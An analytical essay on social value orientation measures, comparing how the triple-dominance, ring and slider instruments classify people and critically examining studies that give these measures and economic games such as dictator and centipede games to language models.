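|---|---|---|---|
| 100/50 and 70/100 | 81.25 each | 70/100 | 0.25 |
| 100/70 and 50/100 | 81.25 each | 100/70 | 0.25 |
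| 100/70 and 90/100 | 92.5 each | 90/100 | 0.50 |
| 100/90 and 70/100 | 92.5 each | 100/90 | 0.50 |
| 100/90 and 50/100 | 91.7 each | 100/90 | 0.67 |
| 100/50 and 90/100 | 91.7 each | 90/100 | 0.67 |
| 90/100 and 100/90 | 95 each | any point | 0 |
| 100/70 and 70/100 | 85 each | any point | 0 |
| 100/50 and 50/100 | 75 each | any point | 0 |

Murphy and colleagues turn the answers into an index. They calculate a person's average distance from the equal points and their average distance from the points with the largest total, then divide the first distance by the sum of the two. A perfect equality-seeker scores zero and a perfect joint-gain maximiser scores one.

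Across Murphy and colleagues' two studies, 79 people made consistently prosocial choices. The most common preference among them was pure joint-gain maximisation (29%), but 54% had an index below 0.5, nearer to equality than to joint-gain maximisation, and 45% had one above 0.5. With 79 people, the 54% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

These figures also contain a misprint. Murphy and colleagues give the median index as 0.571, which is impossible if 54% of the group were below 0.5. If the error is in the percentages, the slim majority may have been on the joint-gain side. Either way, the label "prosocial" covered two large groups with different aims.

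The index also reflects concern for one's own payoff. A linear chooser with a weight of 0.5 doesn't care about equality. On the line from 100/50 to 70/100, it takes 100/50, because half of the other's gain of 50 is less than its own loss of 30. If researchers measure distances as shares of each line and leave out the three lines with a constant total, its index is about 0.65 instead of 1. A middling index can therefore come from partial selfishness as well as from a mixture of the two prosocial motives.

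### Different weights when ahead and behind

Van Lange's 1999 model gives equality its own weight, alongside the weights on the two payoffs. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, prosocials give positive weight to all three, individualists mainly to their own payoff, and competitors positive weight to their own payoff and negative weight to the other's. A simple version is

U = own payoff + w × other's payoff − b × gap,

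where the gap is the absolute difference between the payoffs and b is the weight on equality.

When the chooser is ahead, a unit for the other person also narrows the gap, so it is worth w + b. A unit for the chooser widens the gap, so it is worth 1 − b. The effective weight on the other's payoff is (w + b)/(1 − b), if b is below one. When the chooser is behind, the effects on the gap are reversed, and the effective weight is (w − b)/(1 + b).

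| w | b | Effective weight when ahead | Effective weight when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

These three people each choose the prosocial option in all nine items of the triple-dominance measure. None of the measure's 27 options gives the chooser less than the other person, so the answers depend only on the weight the chooser puts on the other's payoff when ahead. But if each of them had 70 and could decide whether a stranger got 100 or 70, the first would choose 100, the second would be indifferent and the third would choose 70.

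The slider does slightly better. On exact lines, the first person scores 37.1° and the other two score 28.6°. It can't distinguish the second from the third because only one of the six lines, from 85/85 to 50/100, puts the chooser behind at every point except the equal end, and both choose 85/85 on that line, as nearly everyone does.

Economists have developed tests that separate the two weights. *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach* (Kerschbamer, 2015) introduced the Equality Equivalence Test, which classifies people by basic features of their preferences without assuming a particular utility formula. The test also produces a two-dimensional index.

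Two numbers help when someone weights another person's payoff differently when behind and when ahead, because a single angle between the two weights would describe neither situation. Suppose someone likes 70/70 (their own payoff first) exactly as much as 76/100. They need 6 extra units to accept the other person getting 30 more, so their weight when behind is −6/30, or −0.2. If they also like 70/70 exactly as much as 85/40, they need 15 extra units to accept the other person getting 30 less, so their weight when ahead is 15/30, or 0.5.

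Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, fitted a model that allows for both payoff differences and reciprocity, and estimated the types from the data. They found three types, none of them purely selfish. People of two types put positive weight on others' payoffs, one type much more than the other. People of the third, "behindness averse" type put a large negative weight on others' payoffs when behind but behave selfishly otherwise.

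The usual instruments would classify a behindness-averse person as individualistic. When ahead, this person puts no weight on the other's payoff, so they make nine individualistic choices on the triple-dominance measure. On the slider, they make the same choices as someone who is always selfish. Neither instrument would reveal that they might pay to stop someone else from getting ahead.

This asymmetry could help explain why proselfs sometimes care about equality. *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism?* (Van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer, 2006) found that individualists demanded equal outcomes just as prosocials did when their outcomes depended on each other, and concluded that fairness norms may override social value orientation. Individualists might also demand equality because they dislike getting less than others, in which case they might not object to getting more.

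The same rule can also appeal to people for different reasons. In *All is well that ends well, at least for proselfs*, Stouten, de Cremer and van Daele (2005) studied how people felt about a group member who violated equality. Proselfs' reactions depended on whether the group had succeeded, while prosocials' did not. The researchers infer that prosocials valued the equality rule for its fairness and proselfs for its efficiency.

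### Indifference and rivalry

The label "proself" covers both individualists and competitors. When their own payoff stays the same, an individualist with a weight of zero doesn't care whether a stranger gets 85 or 15, while a competitor prefers the stranger to get 15.

Individualists and competitors both defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, but they can behave differently when the game is repeated. Liu and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Kuhlman and Marshello in which some people played against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. Individualists learned to cooperate, as prosocials did, but competitors did not. This makes sense if competitors want to be ahead, because mutual cooperation earns more points than mutual defection but gives neither player a lead.

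Liu and colleagues report 13.7% competitors on the triple-dominance measure and 2.7% on the slider, but these percentages have different denominators because the first excludes the 1,349 people without a triple-dominance type. Among the 6,672 people with a type on both measures, 913 were competitors on the triple-dominance measure and 192 on the slider.

The table shows how the two classifications overlap. The last column follows from the totals that Liu and colleagues report.

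| Slider type | Triple-dominance prosocial | Triple-dominance individualistic | Triple-dominance competitive | No triple-dominance type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 2,934 | 606 | 215 | 717 |
| Individualistic | 647 | 1,546 | 532 | 611 |
| Competitive | 13 | 13 | 166 | 21 |

Of the 192 people whom the slider classified as competitive, 166 were also competitive on the triple-dominance measure. But the slider classified only 18% of the 913 triple-dominance competitors as competitive. It classified 58% as individualistic and 24% as prosocial.

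Liu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the slider having few distinctly competitive options. Only items 1 and 2 clearly separate a competitor from an individualist. In item 1, the chooser's own payoff is fixed, and in item 2, the chooser has to accept a lower payoff to increase their lead.

The answers fit this explanation fairly well. Triple-dominance competitors and individualists differed by 1.36 standard deviations on item 1 and 0.47 on item 2. They differed only slightly on item 4 and not significantly on the other three items.

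However, competitors often didn't take the competitive option when they had one. On item 1, where the options range from 45° (giving the other person 85) to −45° (giving 15), their average was −0.9°. If each had chosen one of the two ends, about half would have given 85. A linear chooser who was competitive on the triple-dominance measure would always have given 15.

The triple-dominance measure may therefore classify too many people as competitors, and the slider may classify too few. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out the first possibility, though they think the slider's tendency to miss competitors is more important. They suggest that a separate competitive option might encourage people to compete, or that a continuous line might discourage them.

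The 215 people who were competitive on one measure and prosocial on the other are particularly hard to explain. A linear chooser would need a weight below about −0.3 for the first result and above 0.41 for the second. Completely random answers can explain only a few of these cases. About 780 people failed the slider's transitivity check, which catches roughly five in eight sets of random answers, so at most about 1,250 people answered at random. Fewer than 30 of them should get this combination by chance. Most of the 215 must have misunderstood one of the tasks, made errors that were not completely random, or responded differently to the two formats.

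Liu and colleagues also argue that having a competitive option changes the behaviour of people who aren't competitors. They found that prosocials were more prosocial on item 1 than on item 6, and that individualists were more individualistic on item 4 than on item 5. The payoffs could explain both results. Giving the other person more doesn't reduce the chooser's own payoff on item 1, but reduces it by up to 15 on item 6. The most selfish option is at −45° on item 4 and at 0° on item 5, so a selfish person has a lower angle on item 4 even with the same motives.

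There is better evidence that competitors are a distinct group. Liu and colleagues measured social mindfulness, or leaving other people a choice, for example by taking one of several blue caps instead of the only orange one. Under the triple-dominance classification, prosocials left the other person a choice 68% of the time, individualists 59% and competitors 51%. When asked how many people out of 100 would return a lost wallet, prosocials said 41 on average, individualists 37 and competitors 32. But individualists and competitors did not differ significantly on a three-question scale of general trust.

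Liu and colleagues also pooled earlier studies of social dilemmas and found that competitors cooperated 0.34 standard deviations less than individualists and 0.88 less than prosocials. The results of a study that combines individualists and competitors therefore depend partly on the proportion of competitors in its sample. On the triple-dominance measure, that proportion ranged from 3.3% in Sweden to 31.0% in South Africa.

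### One person, several types

Murphy and colleagues gave the same students all three instruments and checked how often they received the same type:

- Triple-dominance and ring: 67%
- Triple-dominance and slider: 74%
- Ring and slider: 75%

Liu and colleagues found that the triple-dominance and slider measures assigned the same type to 70% of people, ranging from 48% in South Africa to 81% in Switzerland. Because there are so few types, about 44% of people would have received the same type on both measures even if the two classifications had been unrelated.

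Measurement error limits how often the two measures can agree. Liu and colleagues put the maximum at about 80%, but this is only a rough guide because they calculated it by combining a percentage (70% of students kept their triple-dominance type in a retest) with a correlation (0.91 between slider scores). It still suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the unreliability of each instrument.

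The two measures would give some people different types even if those people made no errors. A linear chooser who puts a weight of w = 0.35 on the other person's payoff is prosocial on the triple-dominance measure, where the cut-off is about 0.3, but individualistic on the slider, where it is 0.41. This chooser prefers 480/480 (valued at 648) to 540/280 (638) on the triple-dominance measure, and 100/50 (117.5) to 85/85 (114.75) on the slider.

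This difference in cut-offs probably explains little of the disagreement in Liu and colleagues' data. It could lead people to be classified as prosocial on the triple-dominance measure and individualistic on the slider, but not the reverse. Yet 647 people had that combination and 606 had the reverse, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Errors and nonlinear preferences are more likely to explain most of these cases.

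A person's score can also change when the slider's payoffs stay the same. The researchers in *Playing a Game or Making a Decision* gave 192 people its choices in four ways:

- One person's choices decided the payoffs of both.
- People chose before knowing whether they would be the decision-maker or the recipient.
- Both people chose, and both sets of choices counted.
- Both sets of choices counted, and people saw every combined result in a matrix.

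Across the four versions, the average score stayed between 17.3° and 18.8°, but only 37 people had scores that stayed within 5°. The researchers argue that the individual changes were too large to be measurement error alone, since retests of the slider give much more stable scores.

One reason a person's score changes may be that their beliefs about the other person change. When both people's choices affect the payoffs, someone may want to be generous only if they think the other person is likely to be generous too. A stable group average can therefore hide large changes in individual scores.

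### Differences within a type

Two linear choosers with weights of 0.5 and 2 are both prosocial on the slider. Given 150 to divide, with a limit of 100 for each person, the first keeps 100 and the second keeps 50. A prosocial at 23° may also have more in common with an individualist at 22° than with a prosocial at 50°.

Liu and colleagues tested whether these differences matter by using types and slider scores to predict social mindfulness and three measures of trust. They compared the models using Akaike's information criterion, which balances accuracy against complexity and is lower for better models. The slider score did better than either instrument's types on all four outcomes, by 15 to 132 points. Sorting people into types therefore loses useful information, although this doesn't make the scores strong predictors. Slider types explained only about 5% of the variation in social mindfulness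 and less than 2% in each measure of trust.

The triple-dominance measure also leaves some people without a type, 16.8% in Liu and colleagues' data. The slider classified 53% of these people as prosocial and 45% as individualistic, so they were not simply competitors or altruists who couldn't find a suitable option. Some may have answered carelessly, since random answers also produce roughly equal numbers of slider prosocials and individualists. Others may have mixed generous and selfish choices to express a compromise.

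A type also applies only to the kind of recipient described in the instructions. Someone might put a weight of 0.6 on a friend's payoff, 0.35 on a stranger's and −0.5 on a rival's. If they were a linear chooser, the slider would classify them as prosocial, individualistic and competitive respectively. Sawyer's 1966 study found sharp differences of this kind.

The focus on strangers may partly explain why studies find so few altruists. Liu and colleagues point out that these studies seldom include anything that might trigger altruism, such as another person's suffering. Someone classified as individualistic after dividing points with an anonymous student might still make large sacrifices for their family.

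### The case for types

One argument for types is that slider scores seem to cluster, with one peak in the individualistic region and another in the prosocial region. If most people belong to one of two groups, dividing them between the peaks loses less information than dividing a single smooth distribution.

But the slider could produce two peaks even if people's weights had no gap. If a population of linear choosers had weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 41% would score 7.82°, 57% would score 37.09°, and the remaining 2% would fall in between. The two peaks would come from the slider's cut-offs at 0.41 and 0.43. Curved preferences would spread the scores out, so the cut-offs may not fully explain the peaks in real data, but the peaks alone are weak evidence for two kinds of people.

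Types also make it easier to compare results with older studies, many of which used the triple-dominance measure and have no angles to report. Among people in Liu and colleagues' data who had a type on both measures, 54% were prosocial on the triple-dominance measure and 56% on the slider. Shares of prosocials can therefore be compared between old and new studies, even though the two measures often classify the same person differently. Shares of competitors can't be compared this way, because the triple-dominance measure yields nearly five times as many as the slider.

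The strongest evidence for types is how well they predict choices. Bruhin and colleagues found that separate estimates of each person's preferences predicted new choices only slightly better than their three types did. They also found that people's types were stable over time. A few types may predict so well because estimates for one person contain a lot of error, which averages out when researchers estimate a single set of weights for a whole group.

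But these results don't support the traditional categories. Bruhin and colleagues' types differ in how much weight people put on others' payoffs and whether that weight changes when they fall behind. Liu and colleagues describe a Swiss study that also found three groups, one mainly selfish, one altruistic and one inequality averse. Very few people in that study were competitive, perhaps partly because Switzerland has few competitive people. In both studies, the researchers could identify these groups only by observing choices that separate motives the usual labels combine.

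## Giving the slider to language models

To give a language model the slider measure, researchers can put the instructions and nine options for each of the six items into a prompt, ask for a number from 1 to 9, and apply the usual formula to the answers. This is elicitation, because the prompt doesn't tell the model what to value and the score is supposed to reveal it. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on these models, reports that SVO tests have mostly found prosocial tendencies, but it describes such profiles as highly dependent on context and methodologically fragile.

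The formula gives an angle for any six answers, including answers that have nothing to do with the payoffs. Anyone who reads a model's angle as a weight therefore has to show that the model's answers depended on the payoffs.

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the six primary items to eight models. OpenAI made four of them, GPT-5.1 and three sizes of GPT-5.4 (the full model, Mini and Nano). Alibaba made two (Qwen3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters), Google DeepMind one (Gemma 4) and Meta one (Llama 3.3). The researchers used only models they could run without reasoning, the working that many current models write out before they answer.

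### From probabilities to a score

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Saponara and colleagues read the probabilities of the five most likely first tokens rather than collecting finished answers, and rescaled the digits' probabilities to add up to one for each item. They could therefore measure probabilities for at most five of the nine options. This matters little if one or two options have most of the probability, but it distorts the result if the probability is spread almost evenly across the options.

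The researchers then multiplied the probabilities across the six items, treating the choices as independent, to get a probability for every possible set of answers and so for every score. This describes fairly well a model given each item in a separate prompt without its earlier answers, but it doesn't show how varied a group of consistent choosers would be.

Suppose a group is made up of linear choosers, half of whom score 7.82° and half 37.09°. The two halves answer differently on only two items, the line from 85/15 to 50/100 and the line from 100/50 to 85/85. Now suppose a model gives each half's answer 50% of the time on those two items. If its choices are independent, it scores 7.82°, 16.26°, 28.6° and 37.09° with equal probability, so half the time it gets a score that nobody in the group has. The group and the model both average about 22.4°. An average score from this method can therefore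 match a human average even when the distributions are quite different.

### Choosing, predicting and reversing the options

Each model answered two prompts, each with the nine options in their standard order and in reverse, which made four conditions. One prompt told the model that it was a participant in a behavioural experiment and should make the choice it most preferred. The other told it that it was an expert in predicting human decisions and should predict the choice a participant would most prefer.

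Scores were higher on average when the models predicted a participant's choice than when they chose for themselves. Most models' scores changed only a little, but with the options in the standard order, GPT-5.4's score went from self-interested to prosocial. Reversing the options tended to lower scores. The averages for Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano fell, while GPT-5.4's rose.

The two effects don't count equally against the score, because a person could choose one split and predict that others would choose another without having unstable preferences. Someone who keeps 100 and leaves a stranger 50 may well believe that most people would take 85 each. GPT-5.4's change shows that a researcher must decide whether to ask for a choice or a prediction, and can't use one as a substitute for the other.

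The order effect is more damaging. Reversing a list doesn't change the nine divisions in it, so a chooser who ranks them by their payoffs will pick the same one, unless several tie for best. This holds for choosers with linear values, logarithmic values or a dislike of inequality. If a model's score depends on the order, something other than the payoffs is contributing to it.

Saponara and colleagues also note that all the average scores fell within the range of the most common scores in their human sample, 8°, 35° and 37°. This standard is very easy to meet, since even random answers average about 22.6°, in the middle of that range.

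### Position bias

A model with a position bias favours options because of where they are in a list. In the items in Saponara and colleagues' prompts, the lines don't all run in the same direction. For example, the line between 100/50 and 50/100 starts at the selfish end, while the line between 50/100 and 85/15 starts at the generous end. A model with an extreme bias, which always took the first option, would choose 100/50, 85/15, 50/100, 50/100, 85/85 and 100/50.

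| Rule | Average to self | Average to other | Slider score | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 78.3 | 66.7 | 30.5° | Prosocial |
| Always the middle option | 80.3 | 62.8 | 22.9° | Prosocial |
| Always the last option | 81.7 | 58.3 | 14.7° | Individualistic |

These scores, calculated from the published items, show that a chooser who ignores every payoff can be classified as either of the two common types, and that reversing the list would change its type. Saponara and colleagues don't attribute their models' scores to this kind of position bias, and their averages can't establish it as the cause.

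A weaker bias has a smaller effect. If a linear chooser that would otherwise score 7.82° picked the first option on a quarter of the items regardless of the payoffs, it would score about 12° in the standard order and 9° in the reversed one. A prosocial chooser that would otherwise score 37.09° would get about 36° and 33° with the same bias. Reversing the list therefore lowers the score of a chooser that favours earlier options, which matches most of the movement, and raises the score of one that favours later options, which matches the result for GPT-5.4. Other explanations could account for the same directions.

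Averaging the two orders removes the difference between them, but the bias still pulls every score towards the middle. A chooser who always takes the first option averages 22.6°, the same as one who answers at random.

The transitivity check would catch the extreme cases. Always taking the first option implies preferring 100/50 to 50/100, 50/100 to 85/15, and 85/15 to 100/50, which is a cycle. Always taking the last option reverses all three preferences, which is also a cycle. The length test that de Matos Fernandes and colleagues used on people would catch both rules too, since each gives a point about 33 units from 50/50, short of their minimum of 35. Saponara and colleagues report average scores, not how often the models' answers would pass either test, but this could be calculated from the probabilities they collected.

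### Two centipede games

If a slider score measures what a model values, it should help explain what the model does elsewhere. Saponara and colleagues tested this with two centipede games. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game ("take") or let it continue ("pass") while a shared pot grows. In both games, the pot started at 40 and grew by 40 each turn, and the player who took got 75% of it while the other player got the rest. The games differed only if the second player passed on the sixth and last turn, which gave both players nothing in the zero-end game and 140 each in the fair-end game.

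The table shows when a linear chooser would pass if it expected the other player to take at the next turn. The weights are calculated from the payoffs.

| Turn | Taking gives (self/other) | Passing gives (self/other) | Passing is better if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30/10 | 20/60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 60/20 | 30/90 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 90/30 | 40/120 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 120/40 | 50/150 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 150/50 | 60/180 | 0.69 |
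| 6, zero-end | 180/60 | 0/0 | (no positive weight) |
| 6, fair-end | 180/60 | 140/140 | 0.50 |

Two selfish players who reason backwards from the last turn will end either game immediately. The second player would take on turn 6, so the first player should take on turn 5, and so on back to the start. With larger weights, the players' choices start to depend on the ending. Two linear choosers who know that they both have a weight of 0.6 would take on turn 4 of the zero-end game but never in the fair-end game.

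The people in the original experiment, 164 in one game and 162 in the other, did respond to the ending. The prospect of a fair outcome led them to cooperate more, and those with higher slider scores were more cooperative. The models mostly played the same way in both games, and their choices were closer to all-or-nothing than people's were:

- GPT-5.4 Nano, the smaller Qwen model and Gemma 4 almost always took on most turns.
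- GPT-5.4 almost always took from the third turn onwards.
- GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 3.3 became less likely to take on turn 4 of both games and on turn 6 of the fair-end game.
- GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, and in the zero-end game became likely to take only in the second half.

The researchers compared each model's average slider score with the average point at which its games ended, and found no relationship in either game.

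This result is weaker than it sounds. With eight models, a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and in people the correlation between SVO and cooperation is only about 0.3. Three of the models (GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and the smaller Qwen model) each had less than a 23% chance of answering all the comprehension questions about the game correctly, so their play may not reflect how they weigh the payoffs. Even a correct slider score would leave much of a linear chooser's play undetermined. Weights of 0.45 and 0.90 both give a score of 37.09°, but two players with a weight of 0.45 would stop the zero-end game on turn 3, while two with a weight of 0.90 would stop it on turn 6.

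GPT-5.4 provides more direct evidence against the score. The models' play changed little between the participant prompt and the prediction prompt, and it also held up when the player labels and the action labels were swapped. But GPT-5.4's slider type changed with the prompt, so the slider type doesn't track whatever makes the model take from the third turn onwards.

The last turn of the fair-end game would make a better comparison than the average stopping point. Nobody moves after it, so expectations about the other player don't matter, and the player chooses between 180/60 and 140/140, as in a decomposed game. A linear chooser passes if w is above 0.5. By this standard, GPT-5.1 has a weight above 0.5 and GPT-5.4 has a weight below it. If the slider measures the same weight, it should put GPT-5.1 at 37.09° or higher. Reciprocity might still affect the choice, because both players have passed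 at least twice by then.

### Equal splits in dictator games

Most other evidence on how models divide resources comes from dictator games. In Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues' *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), eight models, including versions of DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT, usually divided the money equally. When they didn't, most tended to give away more than half. People give away about 28% on average. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave more than people did.

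An equal split is hard to reconcile with any constant weight, even though these results look like evidence of a high altruism weight. A linear chooser dividing a fixed sum keeps everything or gives everything away, unless w is exactly one. A model that reliably gives half is more likely following a rule of equal division. The same rule scores 37.48° on the slider, which a researcher could easily mistake for a weight between 0.43 and 1.

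The same models can also look generous in one game and selfish in another. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Qwen gave more than people in the dictator game but contributed less than people in a public goods game, where players decide how much to put into a shared fund. A higher weight on others' payoffs should have raised both its giving and its contributions.

Einwiller and colleagues tested whether the splits held when they varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They wrote ten neutral versions of the task and ran each ten times. DeepSeek and Claude almost always stayed close to an equal split. Gemini was much less stable, and gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so the value of the payoffs can't explain the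 difference. Gemini also gave away a larger share of larger amounts, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Replacing a short system prompt with the long one that DeepSeek uses made several models more generous, including some from other companies.

In *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026), assigning models a human-like identity didn't make them divide money as people do. How closely they matched people varied by model and prompt wording, with no clear pattern. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering gave more under a sad prompt than under a neutral one.

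Dictator games and the slider thus have similar problems. Models often choose the equal split, and some do so consistently, but a consistent equal split is evidence that the model is following a rule rather than weighing the other player's payoff. Models that depart from the equal split often do so in response to changes in wording that don't affect the payoffs.

### Payoffs that nobody receives

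The altruism weight is the value an agent places on a unit going to the other person divided by the value it places on a unit going to itself. If a model places no value on either, the ratio is undefined, but the slider would still give the model a score.

Saponara and colleagues stated in their prompt that the chosen option would determine both participants' earnings. A model has no obvious use for earnings, and the prompt doesn't describe any real recipient. Imaginary payoffs are a concern with people too, since SVO is more weakly related to cooperation in paid studies than in unpaid ones. But a person who imagines receiving 100 francs knows roughly what they could do with them, and their later behaviour with real money can show whether the imagined choice was sincere. For a model, there may be no paid version to compare with. A researcher could make the other participant's payoff real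 by sending the points to a person or a charity, but the model's own payoff would still need to be something it can gain or lose.

We can test part of this without settling what a model can value. If payoffs drive a model's choices, those choices should change at the payoffs its weight predicts. An agent with a weight of 0.5 should give up 15 to bring a stranger 35, but not to bring them 25. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, all with varying payoffs, and found that it cooperated excessively and responded only weakly to incentives. A model that keeps cooperating as the cost rises may have a very high weight, or its cooperation may not depend on the payoffs at all. Telling these apart requires options where cooperating costs enough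 that even an agent with a high weight would stop.

### Whose payoff is "own"?

When a person takes the slider, "you" means that person. When a language model takes it, "you" could mean the model, the character the prompt asks it to play, or the user it is acting for.

Suppose a model puts a weight of one on its user's payoff, 0.3 on a stranger's and none on its own. If it reads "you" as the user, it gives the stranger's payoff 0.3 times the weight of the user's, so it will score 7.82° and count as individualistic. If it reads "you" as itself, only the stranger's payoff matters, so it will score 61.39° and count as altruistic. The same weights can therefore produce either type, and researchers can't tell from the score alone how the model read "you".

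Saponara and colleagues' participant prompt invites the model to play a participant about whom it knows nothing else. The most natural answer may be whatever a typical participant would choose, which would make this prompt a less explicit version of the prediction prompt. GPT-5.4 scored differently under the two prompts, which suggests that they aren't interchangeable for every model but doesn't show that the participant prompt reveals the model's own values.

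Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o about buying a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of others. Unlike people, the model consistently favoured others over itself, even when the choice involved its own family. But GPT-4o has no family and will never ride in the car, so it had no payoff of its own to give up. Lu and colleagues suggest that its answers may come from general training to be helpful and harmless rather than from reasoning about payoffs.

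The ambiguity matters when a model divides a user's money, because generosity at the user's expense is different from generosity at one's own, and people seem to judge it differently. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate 11 ways of splitting £10. Half read that a person had made the split, and half that a language model had made it on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion. They rated splits as less appropriate when a model had made them, although the most common response didn't change. Someone testing a model that will act for users should therefore name the user in the prompt as the person who gains or loses, and report the score as the model's treatment of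 strangers relative to that user.

### A test in the training data

Murphy and colleagues published the slider's payoffs in 2011, and other papers have since reprinted them along with the formula and the type boundaries. Language models' training text probably includes some of these papers, so a model could give the answers it associates with the test or with the kind of participant who usually takes it. It would then score in the prosocial range because of what it had learned from that text.

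Saponara and colleagues don't mention SVO in their elicitation prompt, but they use the original numbers. Divisions such as 85/15 and 50/100 appear together in few other places, so a model may still recognize the measure. Their results can't show whether this happened, because every condition used the same nine divisions for each item.

As a simple check, a researcher could double every payoff and add 7, which turns the choice between 100/50 and 85/85 into one between 207/107 and 177/177. A linear chooser would choose the corresponding option on every item, and so would someone who also dislikes inequality, because all the gaps double. The score should also stay the same, once the researcher subtracts 107 instead of 50 from each average. If a model answered the new items very differently, its original score probably depended on the familiar numbers. A stable score would be more reassuring,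 although the model might still recognise the structure of the test.

### A fitted weight that measures compromise

A researcher can also estimate a weight without the slider, by fitting a model of choice to repeated decisions. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, fitted a "social weight" to 764 people and 800 agents, all copies of Llama 3.3 prompted with cautious, neutral or risk-seeking personas. The average weight was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and 42% of the agents had a weight of zero or less, compared with 22% of the people.

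These numbers measure something other than the altruism weights discussed so far, though they look similar. In the experiment, two partners each chose one of nine locations. Higher-numbered locations offered larger rewards and a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices, and both received the same reward or loss.

When both payoffs are always equal, own payoff + w × other's payoff equals (1 + w) times a single number. All agents that maximize this sum with w above −1 rank the locations identically, so the task can't measure how much an agent values its partner's payoff. Okada and colleagues' weight applies to the location that the agent expects its partner to choose. An agent with a weight of zero ignores that location, an agent with a weight of one matches it, and an agent with a negative weight moves away from it. The weight therefore measures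 compromise, and someone could compromise out of politeness, or because they think their partner knows more about the predator, without caring about the partner's payoff.

The agents' average also hides large differences between pairings:

| Personas in the pair | Average social weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and neutral | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Risk-seeking and risk-seeking | 0.31 | 0.57 |
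| Risk-seeking and cautious | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Risk-seeking and neutral | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The personas described attitudes to risk and didn't mention other people's welfare, yet the estimated weight ranged from 0.00 to 0.39. The estimates were highest and most scattered in the two pairings whose members already preferred similar locations. In those pairings, following a partner's preference and following one's own lead to nearly the same choices, so the weight is hard to estimate from the data. The comparison between 0.21 and 0.34 therefore depends partly on which personas the researchers paired, and it covers only one model.

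Okada and colleagues' comparison shows more about how the compromise came about. Both people and agents moved towards their partners overall. People also adjusted to their partner's latest move, but the agents showed no detectable reciprocity of this kind. Similar averages can come from different processes, so caution is also needed when a model's slider score falls within the human range.

### Models that reason before answering

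No one appears to have published slider scores for current reasoning models. Saponara and colleagues' method excludes such models because it needs the probabilities of the answer's first token. A researcher could instead ask a reasoning model each item many times and count how often it gives each answer, which would take more compute but wouldn't require the probabilities.

Slider scores obtained without reasoning may not apply to models that reason. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from five families, including two in which the same model ran with and without reasoning. The reasoning models consistently cooperated less and were less likely to punish players who didn't cooperate. If reasoning has a similar effect on the slider, current scores would overstate the prosociality of the models people now use for complicated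 tasks.

Models also differ too much to assume that results from one family hold for another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company that made a model was the strongest predictor of its cooperation. In Saponara and colleagues' centipede games, cooperation differed sharply even between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months apart.

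Models' written reasoning is also evidence. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) sorted 360 samples of reasoning from models managing a shared resource into SVO types. Models in subordinate roles produced more prosocial reasoning than models in charge. When GPT-4o was the leader, it gave prosocial reasons 78% of the time in one version of the game, 90% in another, and half the time in a third. These types describe how a model justified its choices in a particular role and aren't slider scores. A model may also argue for conserving a resource because doing so gives a higher payoff in the long run.

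### A score for one setting

A defender of elicitation can accept most of these results and still find the scores useful. People's scores also depend on the setting, as Greiff and colleagues found when they presented the slider's payoffs in four ways. A company that runs an assistant under one fixed system prompt may only care how the assistant will divide resources under that prompt, and it could predict this from a score that applies only there.

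This view doesn't require a model to have feelings or interests. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose treating language models as economic agents whose preferences researchers can estimate from games and test before deployment. According to Texas McCombs' *Audits Help Change a Chatbot's Bad Behavior*, the researcher Yan Leng measures models' social preferences but treats their "values" as strings of text, without any claim about mental states. On this reading, w summarises a pattern of choices.

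Evidence also suggests that a model's generosity in different games has a common internal source. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that gave away 46.4% in a dictator game under a neutral prompt, 49.1% when told to be generous and 22.1% when told to be selfish. They extracted a direction that separated the model's internal activity under the last two prompts. Pushing the activity along this direction under a neutral prompt changed behaviour in other games too. In a trust game, where a player invests money that the other player may or may not return, the average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with a push towards generosity and fell to 2.8% with a push towards selfishness. The same pushes hardly changed the model's answers to three reasoning puzzles, so they weren't simply raising or lowering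 every number it produced.

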